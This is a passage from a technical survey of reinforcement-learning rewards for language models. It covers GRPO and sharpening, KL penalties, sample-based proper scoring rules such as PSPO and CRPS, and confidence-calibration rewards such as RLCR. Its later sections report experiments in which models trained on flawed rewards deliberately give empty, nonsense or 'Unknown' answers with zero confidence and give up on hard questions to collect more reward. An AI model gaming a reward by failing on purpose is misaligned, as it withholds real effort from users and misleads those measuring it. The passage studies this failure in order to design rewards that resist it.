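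In another experiment, the base model wrote the responses, but the trained model's preferred token replaced the base model's wherever their top choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. The combination recovered 90% of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model did. GRPO had therefore taught the model to make useful choices, but the trained model's narrower distribution limited their value over many attempts. The experiment doesn't show that GRPO created solutions the base model could never find, because the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

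Sampling from a power of the distribution sharpens whole responses, whereas Fan's label-free term concerns final answers, which many different responses can share, so a majority vote is a closer test of that term. Averaged over the four years of AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, GRPO raised majority-vote accuracy from 16.7% to 25.8%. Perfect sharpening of the base model's answers would have left that accuracy about the same, so in this case GRPO changed which answers were most common. In Fan's run with a smaller model, majority-vote accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.

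Other work also finds more than sharpening:

- Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning both to sharpen three models and to reward them for solving maths tasks. Sharpening gave limited gains, and the task reward gave more.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the benefit of training held at every k.
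- *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks. After three rounds, the better of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 from the base model.
- *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to teach a small model a behaviour that it produced about 0.5% of the time. A reward for complete success failed, but a reward for each correct step raised the rate to nearly 50%.

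The last result fits the explanation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a model rarely gets beyond what it can already sample unless training supplies easier steps, because a problem with no correct samples provides no successful reasoning to reinforce.

Linear reward is compatible with both sets of findings. In the 70/30 example, a model that learns to separate the two kinds of problem raises its expected reward from 0.7 to 1, so the objective rewards learning new distinctions. It also rewards giving the mode wherever the model hasn't learned to tell the problems apart.

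### A penalty for leaving a reference model

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With q₀ as the reference distribution, the objective is

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q₀(y)),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum. At the maximum, shifting probability between two answers gains nothing, so r(y) − β(ln(q(y)/q₀(y)) + 1) must be the same for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

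q(y) = q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This optimum preserves variety among correct answers, because a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a model that can't represent that distribution may end up with a quite different one. In a small example with three correct outputs, one candidate policy keeps those outputs in nearly their reference proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is correct 98% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the concentrated policy scores higher under the objective.

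The penalty doesn't in general produce honest distributions over problems that the model can't tell apart. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability, is the same penalty with a uniform reference, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) implies. With two possible answers and a uniform reference, the optimum is:

| How often A is right | Probability of A at β = 0.47 | Probability of A at β = 0.1 |
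|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% |
| 90% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A designer can choose β to get the 70% group right, but the same β makes the model underconfident on the 90% and 99% groups. No β works for all of them because, by the uniqueness argument, only subtracting half the sum of squares turns pass@1 into a strictly proper score, and entropy is a different function.

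The reward must be β ln(t(y)/q₀(y)), plus any constant, for the optimum to equal a target distribution t. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes such a reward as a correction, positive for outputs that the reference makes too rare and negative for those it makes too common. Computing it requires knowing t up to a constant factor, and giving a point for each correct answer doesn't provide that information.

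Under the theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the penalty rules out complete collapse, because every output with nonzero probability under the reference also has nonzero probability at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues reply, in effect, that the penalty only opposes the pull towards collapse and needs careful tuning. The remaining probability can be tiny. For example, at β = 0.04 with a uniform reference, answer B in the 70/30 group keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

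A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. On a planning task where the initial model already gave diverse solutions, β = 0.3 preserved that diversity and gave a pass@8 of 82.5%. On a mathematical task, the same setting gave a pass@8 of 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training.

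### When the mode is the right aim

The mode is the best answer a model can give someone who will use only one answer and cares only whether it is correct. In the 70/30 example, the mode is right 70% of the time, while a random draw from the honest distribution is right only 58% of the time. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) accept that giving the mode is generally not a problem on benchmarks that assume one correct answer. As a counterexample, they describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor needs to hear both possibilities to order the right tests.

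If a model gives an honest distribution, a majority vote over its samples will usually return the most likely answer, A, though this requires generating more answers. But a model that always answers A will never produce a less likely answer, B, however many times it is sampled. Training for the mode therefore makes most sense as a last step before a model is used to give single answers. It makes least sense while the model is still learning, or when a checker can pick the correct answer out of many attempts.

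## Scoring a model's distribution through its samples

A proper scoring rule needs the model's answer distribution q, which is infeasible to compute for a model that reasons before it answers. The probability of one complete response is easy to compute, but the probability of the answer "42" is the sum over all responses that end in "42", and there are too many to enumerate. The only practical way to learn about q is to sample responses and look at their answers.

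Designers therefore need scores that take a batch of sampled answers in place of q. Such a score is strictly proper if the honest distribution alone maximizes the expected score, averaged over both the samples and the outcome.

### Why observed frequencies fail

An obvious method is to sample n answers, compute how often each one appears, and put these frequencies into an ordinary proper score. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, prove that the method is improper for every n when the score is squared error.

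Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, and a model that produces heads with probability q. Draw ten flips from the model and penalize the squared difference between their frequency of heads and 0.1. The expected penalty is

(q − 0.1)² + q(1 − q)/10.

The second term is the variance of the frequency, which falls as q moves towards zero, so a model can lower its expected penalty by producing heads too rarely. The expected penalty is lowest at q = (0.1 − 1/20)/(1 − 1/10), or about 0.056. The minimum is 0.0072, compared with 0.0090 for the honest model. With 100 flips the best q is about 0.096, and with five or fewer the best model never produces heads.

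The error comes from the sum of squared probabilities, Σ q(a)², which is the chance that two independent samples match. Squaring the frequencies amounts to comparing every sample with every sample, including itself, and a sample always matches itself. The remedy is to count only pairs of different samples. This gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score:

2 × (share of samples that equal y) − (share of pairs of different samples that match).

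Two samples, x₁ and x₂, are enough to compute the estimate, which adds 1 for each sample that equals y and subtracts 1 if x₁ = x₂. The result is 1 if at least one sample is right, −1 if both give the same wrong answer, and 0 if they give different wrong answers.

In the example where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that always answers A scores 1 on 70% of questions and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.4. A model that samples its two answers from the honest distribution scores 1 on the 79% of questions where at least one answer is right and −1 on the 21% where it repeats a wrong answer, for an average of 0.58. These averages equal the exact Brier scores from the first section.

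### Which scores a fixed number of samples can estimate

The pair estimate is one case of a general theorem. Suppose a score uses n samples. The probability of drawing a particular sequence of n answers is a product of n of the model's probabilities. The expected score is a weighted sum of such products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n in those probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues also prove the converse. If the expected value of a proper score is a polynomial of degree n, then n is the smallest number of samples that can estimate it without bias.

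If a rule grades one sampled answer at a time, its expected score is linear in the model's distribution q. No linear score is strictly proper, so no such rule can elicit a distribution, whatever partial credit it gives. A reward for correct answers is the simplest such rule. The Brier score is quadratic in q, so it needs two samples from the model. It is linear in the true distribution p, so it needs only one observed outcome. Neither number depends on how many answers are possible.

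The spherical score divides by a square root and the log score takes a logarithm, so neither has a polynomial expected value, and no fixed number of samples can estimate either one without bias. This is easier to see for the log score, whose expected value falls without limit as the model's probability for a possible outcome approaches zero. A fixed number of samples from a finite set of answers can produce only finitely many batches, so if every batch gets a finite score, the average can't fall below the lowest of those scores.

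A random number of samples removes the obstacle. Frongillo and colleagues draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, with a chosen mean α. Let m be the number of samples that differ from the outcome y. Then m also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean α(1 − q(y)), and the average of m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)/αᵏ is exactly (1 − q(y))ᵏ. Substituting this into the series for the logarithm from the previous section gives an unbiased estimate of the log score:

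−[m/α + m(m − 1)/(2α²) + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/(3α³) + …].

The terms are zero once k is larger than m, so the sum is finite for every batch.

This proves that the log score can be estimated, but it is not a practical reward. With α = 10, a batch with three wrong answers scores −0.33, one with ten scores −1.9, and one with twenty scores −62. The penalty grows so quickly with m that the estimate has infinite variance unless the model is certain of the right answer. MaxRL instead keeps only the first terms of the series, so it is not quite proper.

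### Proper Scoring Policy Optimization

Fan turns the pair estimate of the Brier score into a reinforcement-learning method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO). It starts from the split of pass@1 into a Brier part and a label-free term, and removes the label-free term for most of training. The model samples a group of G responses to a problem, as in GRPO, and a program sorts them by final answer. Each response then gets the reward

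r − (share of the other G − 1 responses with the same answer),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Training also subtracts a baseline, or typical reward, and GRPO uses the group average. This is harmless for r alone because it only scales the average update by (G − 1)/G. But the share of matching answers depends on pairs of responses, so each response also affects the others' rewards, and subtracting the group average scales this part of the update by (G − 2)/G. The penalty for common answers is therefore too weak, and some of the label-free term remains, with weight 1/(G − 1).

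With groups of eight, the remaining weight is 1/7, and the best report in the 70/30 example becomes about 73% for A. With groups of four, the best report becomes 80%. With groups of two, the penalty cancels completely, and the objective is pass@1 again.

To correct the bias, Fan computes each response's baseline only from the other responses. The result, which is unbiased for groups of three or more, is

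G/(G − 1) × (r − group average of r) − G/(G − 2) × (share − group average of the shares).

Suppose that two of eight responses give the correct answer, four give the same wrong answer, and the other two give different wrong answers. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes the response up or down.

| Response | r | Share of the other seven | Reward | PSPO | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
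| Correct (two) | 1 | 1/7 | 0.86 | +1.00 | +0.86 |
| Common wrong answer (four) | 0 | 3/7 | −0.43 | −0.52 | −0.29 |
| Rare wrong answer (two) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.29 |

PSPO lowers the probability of common wrong answers and leaves rare ones almost unchanged. When every response is wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives no update, but PSPO still moves probability away from the most repeated wrong answer. Responses that reach the length limit or omit a final answer count as the same empty answer, so PSPO also penalizes frequent failures of this kind. PSPO's updates are weaker on problems the model mostly gets right. If the correct answer has probability 0.70 and six wrong answers have 0.05 each, the update towards the correct answer is about a third as strong as usual.

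Fan leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards because that division would make the objective improper again. Earlier work by Song and colleagues also penalized repeated answers, but it did so to encourage exploration, with a weight that the designer tunes. Under the Brier score, the weight has to be exactly 1.

PSPO uses the reward above for the first 80% of training. Over the last 20%, it gradually restores the label-free term until the objective is pass@1, which makes single answers more accurate. A designer who plans to take a majority vote over many samples can skip this second stage.

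### Tests of PSPO in simulation

Fan tested PSPO on three simulated tasks, using a small linear model in place of a language model. Every problem has five candidate answers, and each type of problem has a "usual" answer that is right 45% to 85% of the time. The model can learn how often each answer is right for a type of problem and can also learn to use clues about individual problems. The clues are useless in one task. In the other two they indicate the correct answer imperfectly, and the model learns to use them as fast as it learns the frequencies in one task and ten times more slowly in the other. Each method trained the model for 2,000 steps with groups of eight, and the results are averages of three runs.

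| pass@1 / pass@16, in % | Useless clues | Clues learned quickly | Clues learned slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | **64.4** / 64.5 | **80.6** / 91.5 | **76.9** / 86.6 |
| MaxRL | 60.5 / 71.8 | 79.4 / 94.4 | 75.9 / 96.1 |
| Brier reward minus group average | 51.5 / 85.8 | 78.0 / 95.4 | 74.2 / 97.1 |
| PSPO, first stage only | 46.6 / **90.3** | 76.2 / **96.5** | 72.3 / **97.8** |
| PSPO, both stages | 62.3 / 70.8 | 78.5 / 94.9 | 75.4 / 95.8 |

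When the clues were useless, GRPO learned to give the most common answer every time, so 16 attempts were hardly better than one. The first stage of PSPO kept the less common answers, and the correction for the group average added 4.5 points to pass@16.

The task with slowly learned clues is the most informative because PSPO also improved the model's best guess there. After the first stage, the model's most common answer was right on 82.1% of problems under PSPO and 78.7% under GRPO. GRPO had shifted the model towards the usual answer before it learned the clues. Among problems whose correct answer began as a minority answer, GRPO reduced that answer's probability to below 1% in 21% of cases, which left almost no correct samples to learn from. PSPO did this in none. When the model learned the clues quickly, its best guess was about equally accurate under both methods.

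PSPO's single answers were less accurate than GRPO's at the normal sampling temperature on all three tasks. With slowly learned clues, 8% of the problems whose most common answer was right at the start no longer had a right most common answer after the first stage, compared with 4% under GRPO. The second stage also undid part of the gain, lowering the accuracy of the best guess from 82.1% to 80.8%.

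The full method is also not clearly better than MaxRL. On the task with slowly learned clues, MaxRL beat two-stage PSPO on both measures in the table, and it also won at temperature 0.6, by 79.4% to 78.8%. PSPO's stronger result is the high pass@16 of its first stage, which is useful when a model will get several attempts.

The simulations assume that a model concentrates its answers faster than it learns new distinctions. Fan says only training large models can show whether they behave this way, and leaves those results to a later version of the paper. The method also requires answers that a program can sort into groups, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For open-ended proofs, another model would have to judge which ones are equivalent.

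### Scores for numbers and vectors

Counting matches works poorly when the answer is a measured quantity, so scores for numbers use distances instead. Two sampled predictions of a molecule's solubility will rarely agree to the last digit, and counting matches would give a prediction of 1.99 no credit when the true value is 2.00.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is, in the form where higher is better,

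½ E|X − X′| − E|X − y|,

where X and X′ are independent samples from the model, and E means the average over them. The second term rewards samples for being close to the outcome y, and the first rewards them for being spread out. CRPS is strictly proper and, like the Brier score, needs only two samples. It is in fact a collection of squared errors. For every threshold t, it grades the model's probability that the quantity is at most t, then adds up the results.

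In the earlier repair example, the repair takes 1, 2 or 10 days with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Samples from the honest distribution are on average 3.84 days from the outcome, while a model that always outputs the median, 2 days, is off by only 2.8 days on average. Rewarding closeness alone therefore favours the second model. The CRPS also adds half the average distance between samples. Honest samples are 3.84 days apart on average, so their score rises from −3.84 to −1.92. The model that always outputs 2 days has no spread, so its score stays at −2.8.

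The energy score extends CRPS to vectors. It replaces |X − y| with the straight-line distance between X and y, raised to a power α, and makes the same change to the spread term. The score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. At α = 2 it reduces to minus the squared distance between the model's mean and the outcome, so it is no longer strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean has the same expected score.

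### Training language models to predict numbers

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae et al., 2026) used CRPS to train Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to predict a program's running time and memory use, as well as three properties of molecules. The model writes 12 predictions for each input. Each prediction's reward is the CRPS of the whole group minus the CRPS of the group without it.

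Suppose the true value is 5 and three predictions are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error ranks 8 last. Under the CRPS reward, 4 and 8 both get 0.36 and 3 gets 0.11. The prediction of 8 scores well because it is the only one above the true value, while 3 adds little to what 4 already covers.

The researchers compared this reward with two alternatives. One was a squared-error reward for each prediction, whose expected value is highest when every sample equals the mean. The other was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which applies the log score to the digits of the correct number. To check calibration, they measured how often the true value fell inside each model's 90% intervals, after applying the same correction to every model's spread.

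| Training objective | Gap from 90% coverage, average of five datasets | Rank correlation, run time | Typical error, one molecular property (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward | 42 points | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| Log score on the digits | 15 points | 0.61 | 2.76 |
| CRPS reward | **3 points** | **0.66** | **2.36** |

As expected, samples varied less under the squared-error reward, with a standard deviation of 0.001 milliseconds on the run-time task, compared with 0.005 under the CRPS reward. Adding a bonus for variance or entropy to the squared-error reward did not raise the rank correlation on that task, so spread alone doesn't explain the improvement.

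The comparison with fine-tuning is less simple because the log score is also strictly proper. CRPS may have an advantage when data are limited because it rewards predictions close to the true value, while the log score treats digits as unrelated symbols. The CRPS-trained model came first on four of the five datasets. The fine-tuned model had the better CRPS on the fifth, run times, where the CRPS-trained model's narrow distributions did badly on a few difficult cases.

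The reward isn't exactly proper. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their formula counts each prediction's zero distance from itself, the same mistake as in the coin example. With 12 samples, this gives the spread term 11/12 of its proper weight, and subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, lowers that to 10/11. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 or 1, a weight of 10/11 would make 28% the best report when the honest one is 30%. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, and averaging only over pairs of different predictions would remove the part of the bias that comes from the formula. They also keep GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

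Using the CRPS reward added little computation. The model writes the 12 predictions under either reward, and computing the CRPS reward took 83 milliseconds of a training step of about 208 seconds. On the run-time task, the rank correlation was 0.59 with 4 samples, 0.65 with 8, and 0.66 with 12 or 24.

### Training on vectors instead of tokens

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, the earlier example of training without computable probabilities, applies the energy score to chunks of four tokens. A separate network compresses each chunk into a vector of 128 numbers and can recover the tokens from it with over 99.9% accuracy. The language model then predicts the next vector by transforming random noise in a single step.

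In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, the model produces eight sample vectors at each position. Training compares them with one another and with 100 versions of the true vector, which differ because the compression adds random noise. The estimate of the energy score is unbiased because it averages over pairs of different samples. The effect of α matched theory. Small models trained with α between 1 and 1.75 scored 4.3 to 4.7 on the paper's measure of quality, and the one trained with α = 2 scored 0.

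That measure, BrierLM, applies the two-sample Brier estimate to strings of one, two, three and four tokens, then takes the geometric mean of the results and multiplies by 100. It also works for ordinary language models, where it followed the log score closely, with a correlation of 0.966. The strings have to be short because longer samples rarely match the actual text or each other. One small model scored 21.8 out of 100 on single tokens and 1.25 on strings of four.

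| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 6.05 |
| Vector-based, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 5.72 |
| Ordinary, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 8.98 |
| Vector-based, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 8.53 |

The vector-based models performed nearly as well as the ordinary ones with less training compute. They needed less because they predicted four tokens at a time, not because they used the energy score. When each vector stood for a single token, the vector-based model needed more compute than an ordinary one and performed worse.

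### When the probabilities are available

Sampling is unnecessary when a model chooses from a short list without reasoning first. The model can compute the probability of every option in one pass, so training can use the exact gradient of any proper score. Experiments on decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options, show the disadvantages a sampled reward can have in this setting.

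Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, compared five ways to train one small biomedical model. Two optimize a score directly. The other three add random noise to the numbers that the model turns into probabilities, then score the resulting distributions. One of these, a published recipe, makes four noisy distributions per question and moves the model towards those that scored above average, much as GRPO does with sampled answers. Because these three methods score complete distributions, they can use the log score, and each also includes an exact log-score term. In the table, accuracy runs from 0 (guessing) to 100. The calibration error is the gap after temperature scaling, which adjusts how concentrated the probabilities are after training.

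| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, direct | 70.2 | 3.8 |
| Log score plus other proper scores, direct | **70.7** | 3.9 |
| Noisy copies, published recipe | 67.7 | 3.9 |
| Noisy copies, leave-one-out baseline | 69.2 | 3.7 |
| Noisy copies, exact slope for each copy | 69.8 | **3.6** |

The published recipe was 2.5 points less accurate than the direct log score, and 3.0 points less accurate in a second version of the model. Deka traces most of the gap to two steps that GRPO also uses. Including a copy's own reward in the average shrinks the update to three quarters of its proper size. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then makes the update too large. This factor grew from about 4 to 15 as training reduced the noise, and the sampled reward outweighed the exact log-score term. Computing the baseline from only the other copies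 and omitting the division recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Randomness in the updates mattered less. Following the exact slope for each copy made the updates at least 100 times less noisy but improved accuracy only slightly. After temperature scaling, none of the methods was clearly better calibrated than the direct log score. On three tasks not used in training, the ranking changed and the published recipe beat the direct log score, 32.8 to 31.0, so the accuracy result may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

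Another decision model uses the pair estimate itself. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe it in *this-that-model-1.0*, a paper from the company FLock.io. When the correct label is known, they train directly on a mix of the log and Brier scores. When the data record what happened after an action with an uncertain result, they draw 32 answers from the model and estimate the Brier score from these draws and the one observed outcome. The estimate is unbiased, but the model already computes the probability of every option, so they could calculate the score exactly from the same outcome without sampling. They don't compare the two approaches.

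## Rewarding a model for the confidence it states

Grading a model's stated confidence takes only one response rather than a batch of samples. The response contains an answer and the model's stated confidence c that the answer is correct. When Turtel and colleagues trained models to forecast news events, the forecasts did not affect the events. A model that states confidence in its own answer does affect the outcome, because it can write an answer that is likely to be right or one that is sure to be wrong. A proper score for c alone doesn't favour the answer that is likely to be right.

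### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. It gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

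In this section, let p be the chance that a particular answer is correct. The expected reward for giving that answer with confidence c is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)².

For any answer, the best confidence is c = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. In the group of problems where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, answering A with 70% confidence earns an average of 0.49. Answering A with full confidence earns 0.40, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

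RLCR therefore elicits the most likely answer and its probability. It is a case of Frongillo and Kash's combined loss, with v = 1 − c as the expected error rate and h(v) = 2(1 − v). The answer distribution still collapses onto A, so getting probabilities for several answers requires a different output format, which the next section covers.

One side effect is a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. Under the ordinary reward for correctness, either improvement adds 0.05.

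### What RLCR did in experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They split the questions into three equal groups and removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

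"Beyond Binary Rewards" compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The model trained on correctness alone had not learned to state a confidence, so a phrase added to the end of its response prompted it for a number. A second 7B model, trained as a classifier, read the first model's responses and predicted whether each was correct.

The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other datasets of trivia, science, maths and common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

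| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error (points) | Separation | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | **63.0%** | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | **63.0%** | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **3** | **0.69** | **56.2%** | **21** |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the other datasets it was better calibrated than the alternatives, but its calibration error was still large, at 21 points. The model trained only on correctness nearly always stated a confidence of 90% to 100%.

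The gain came mainly from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points when the model rewarded only for correctness wrote an analysis. The RLCR model's error rose from 3 to 9 points when it skipped the analysis.

A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers for training. RLCR and correctness-only training reached almost the same accuracy on maths, 72.7% and 72.9%, but their calibration errors were 10 and 26 points. Here the separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at separating right from wrong answers, scoring 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 only after a short round of supervised training on 500 analyses written by a stronger model. That version's accuracy on non-maths questions fell to 43.8%, mostly because it put stray numbers in the answer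 field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

The size of the improvement also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 36 points to 23.

### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

If the reward is only the squared-error term, without the point for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained the correctness-trained model on this reward, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers and was perfectly calibrated. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 8 points.

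Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent the problem. Suppose the reward is correctness plus the log score of the stated confidence. An honest answer that is right 60% of the time then earns on average

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07.

A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence c receives ln(1 − c), which is about 0. It is therefore the better choice unless the model's best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. The log score is strictly proper, so it makes honest confidence optimal for any given answer. But it also gives higher expected scores to answers whose correctness is easy to predict, including answers that are sure to be wrong.

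Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, its accuracy was 34.4%. However, the log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%.

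### Which rewards resist this

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make both honest confidence and best effort optimal. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model whose answer has success chance p expects

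V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p).

V must never fall as p rises. Otherwise, a model can increase its reward by lowering its own chance of success, for example by sometimes writing gibberish and reducing its stated confidence to match.

The slope of V is f(p) − g(p), plus p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p). The second part is zero when the score is proper, because a small change in confidence gains nothing at the honest report. So V rises wherever a correct answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under a proper score, f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence. This leaves two conditions:

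- The score is proper, which for smooth rewards means that f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c, and that this quantity is never negative.
- At near-zero confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the quantity in the first condition is always positive, honest confidence is the only optimum, and V rises everywhere. The table shows how the conditions apply to the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. In the last two rows, k is a positive number that the designer chooses, A = (k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k, and B = k − ln(k + 1).

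| Reward | f(c), correct | g(c), wrong | Does best effort always pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Yes, but every confidence earns the same |
| Log score only | ln c | ln(1 − c) | No |
| Squared error only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | No |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | No |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | No |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | Yes |
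| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | Yes |
| Overconfidence-k | [(k + 1) ln(1 + kc) − kc]/A | [ln(1 + kc) − kc]/A | Yes |
| Underconfidence-k | [kc + ln(1 − kc/(k + 1))]/B | [kc + (k + 1) ln(1 − kc/(k + 1))]/B | Yes |

RLCR only just meets the second condition. At zero confidence, correct and wrong answers both earn a reward of 0, so any larger weight on the squared error would break the condition. With double the weight, an honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

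The log score fails at every weight if the confidence c can be arbitrarily close to zero, because ln c falls without limit. A designer can still use it by setting a minimum confidence and a small enough weight. Tan and colleagues used a minimum of 1/202 and a weight of about 0.19, which satisfy the conditions for every confidence the model can state.

### Evidence of deliberate errors

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. With the log score or squared error alone, accuracy was below 0.1% on every dataset. The table gives accuracy for some of the other rewards on the team's version of HotpotQA, which has missing paragraphs, and on the easier problems from DeepMath, a set of difficult maths questions.

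| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | **42.5%** | **21.0%** | 53.1% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | **53.3%** |
| RLCR | **63.2%** | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
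| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With twice the squared error in the reward, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This pattern is expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its responses were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. A designer who tracks only overall accuracy could miss this, because gains on easy questions may offset the losses on hard ones.

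The conditions don't predict when the failure will occur. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, both of the flawed rewards left accuracy at about 65%. On another maths dataset, doubling the squared error lowered accuracy by less than half a point, even on problems the model got right only 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. The hybrid reward gave the model no incentive to fail, but it still lost 20 points on DeepMath.

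### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

All the strictly proper rewards are maximised by the same stated confidence, but they penalise errors on either side of it differently. In the threshold representation from the second section, the loss from stating c instead of p comes from the thresholds between them. RLCR weights all thresholds equally, so when p is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04. The hybrid puts more weight on high thresholds, so stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and stating 0.5 by 0.05. A model that can't determine p exactly does better under the hybrid by erring on the low side.

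The overconfidence rewards put more weight on low thresholds. With k = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.004 for stating a confidence of 0.9 and about 0.006 for stating 0.5. These penalties are so small that the reward does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident.

Tan and colleagues found, as expected, that three small models were most overconfident when trained on correctness alone, and that overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards put more weight on high thresholds. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format and so counted as wrong. On one maths dataset, the 3B model was well calibrated under RLCR and the hybrid, but still clearly overconfident under the overconfidence reward with k = 1,000.

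### Paying a model to abstain

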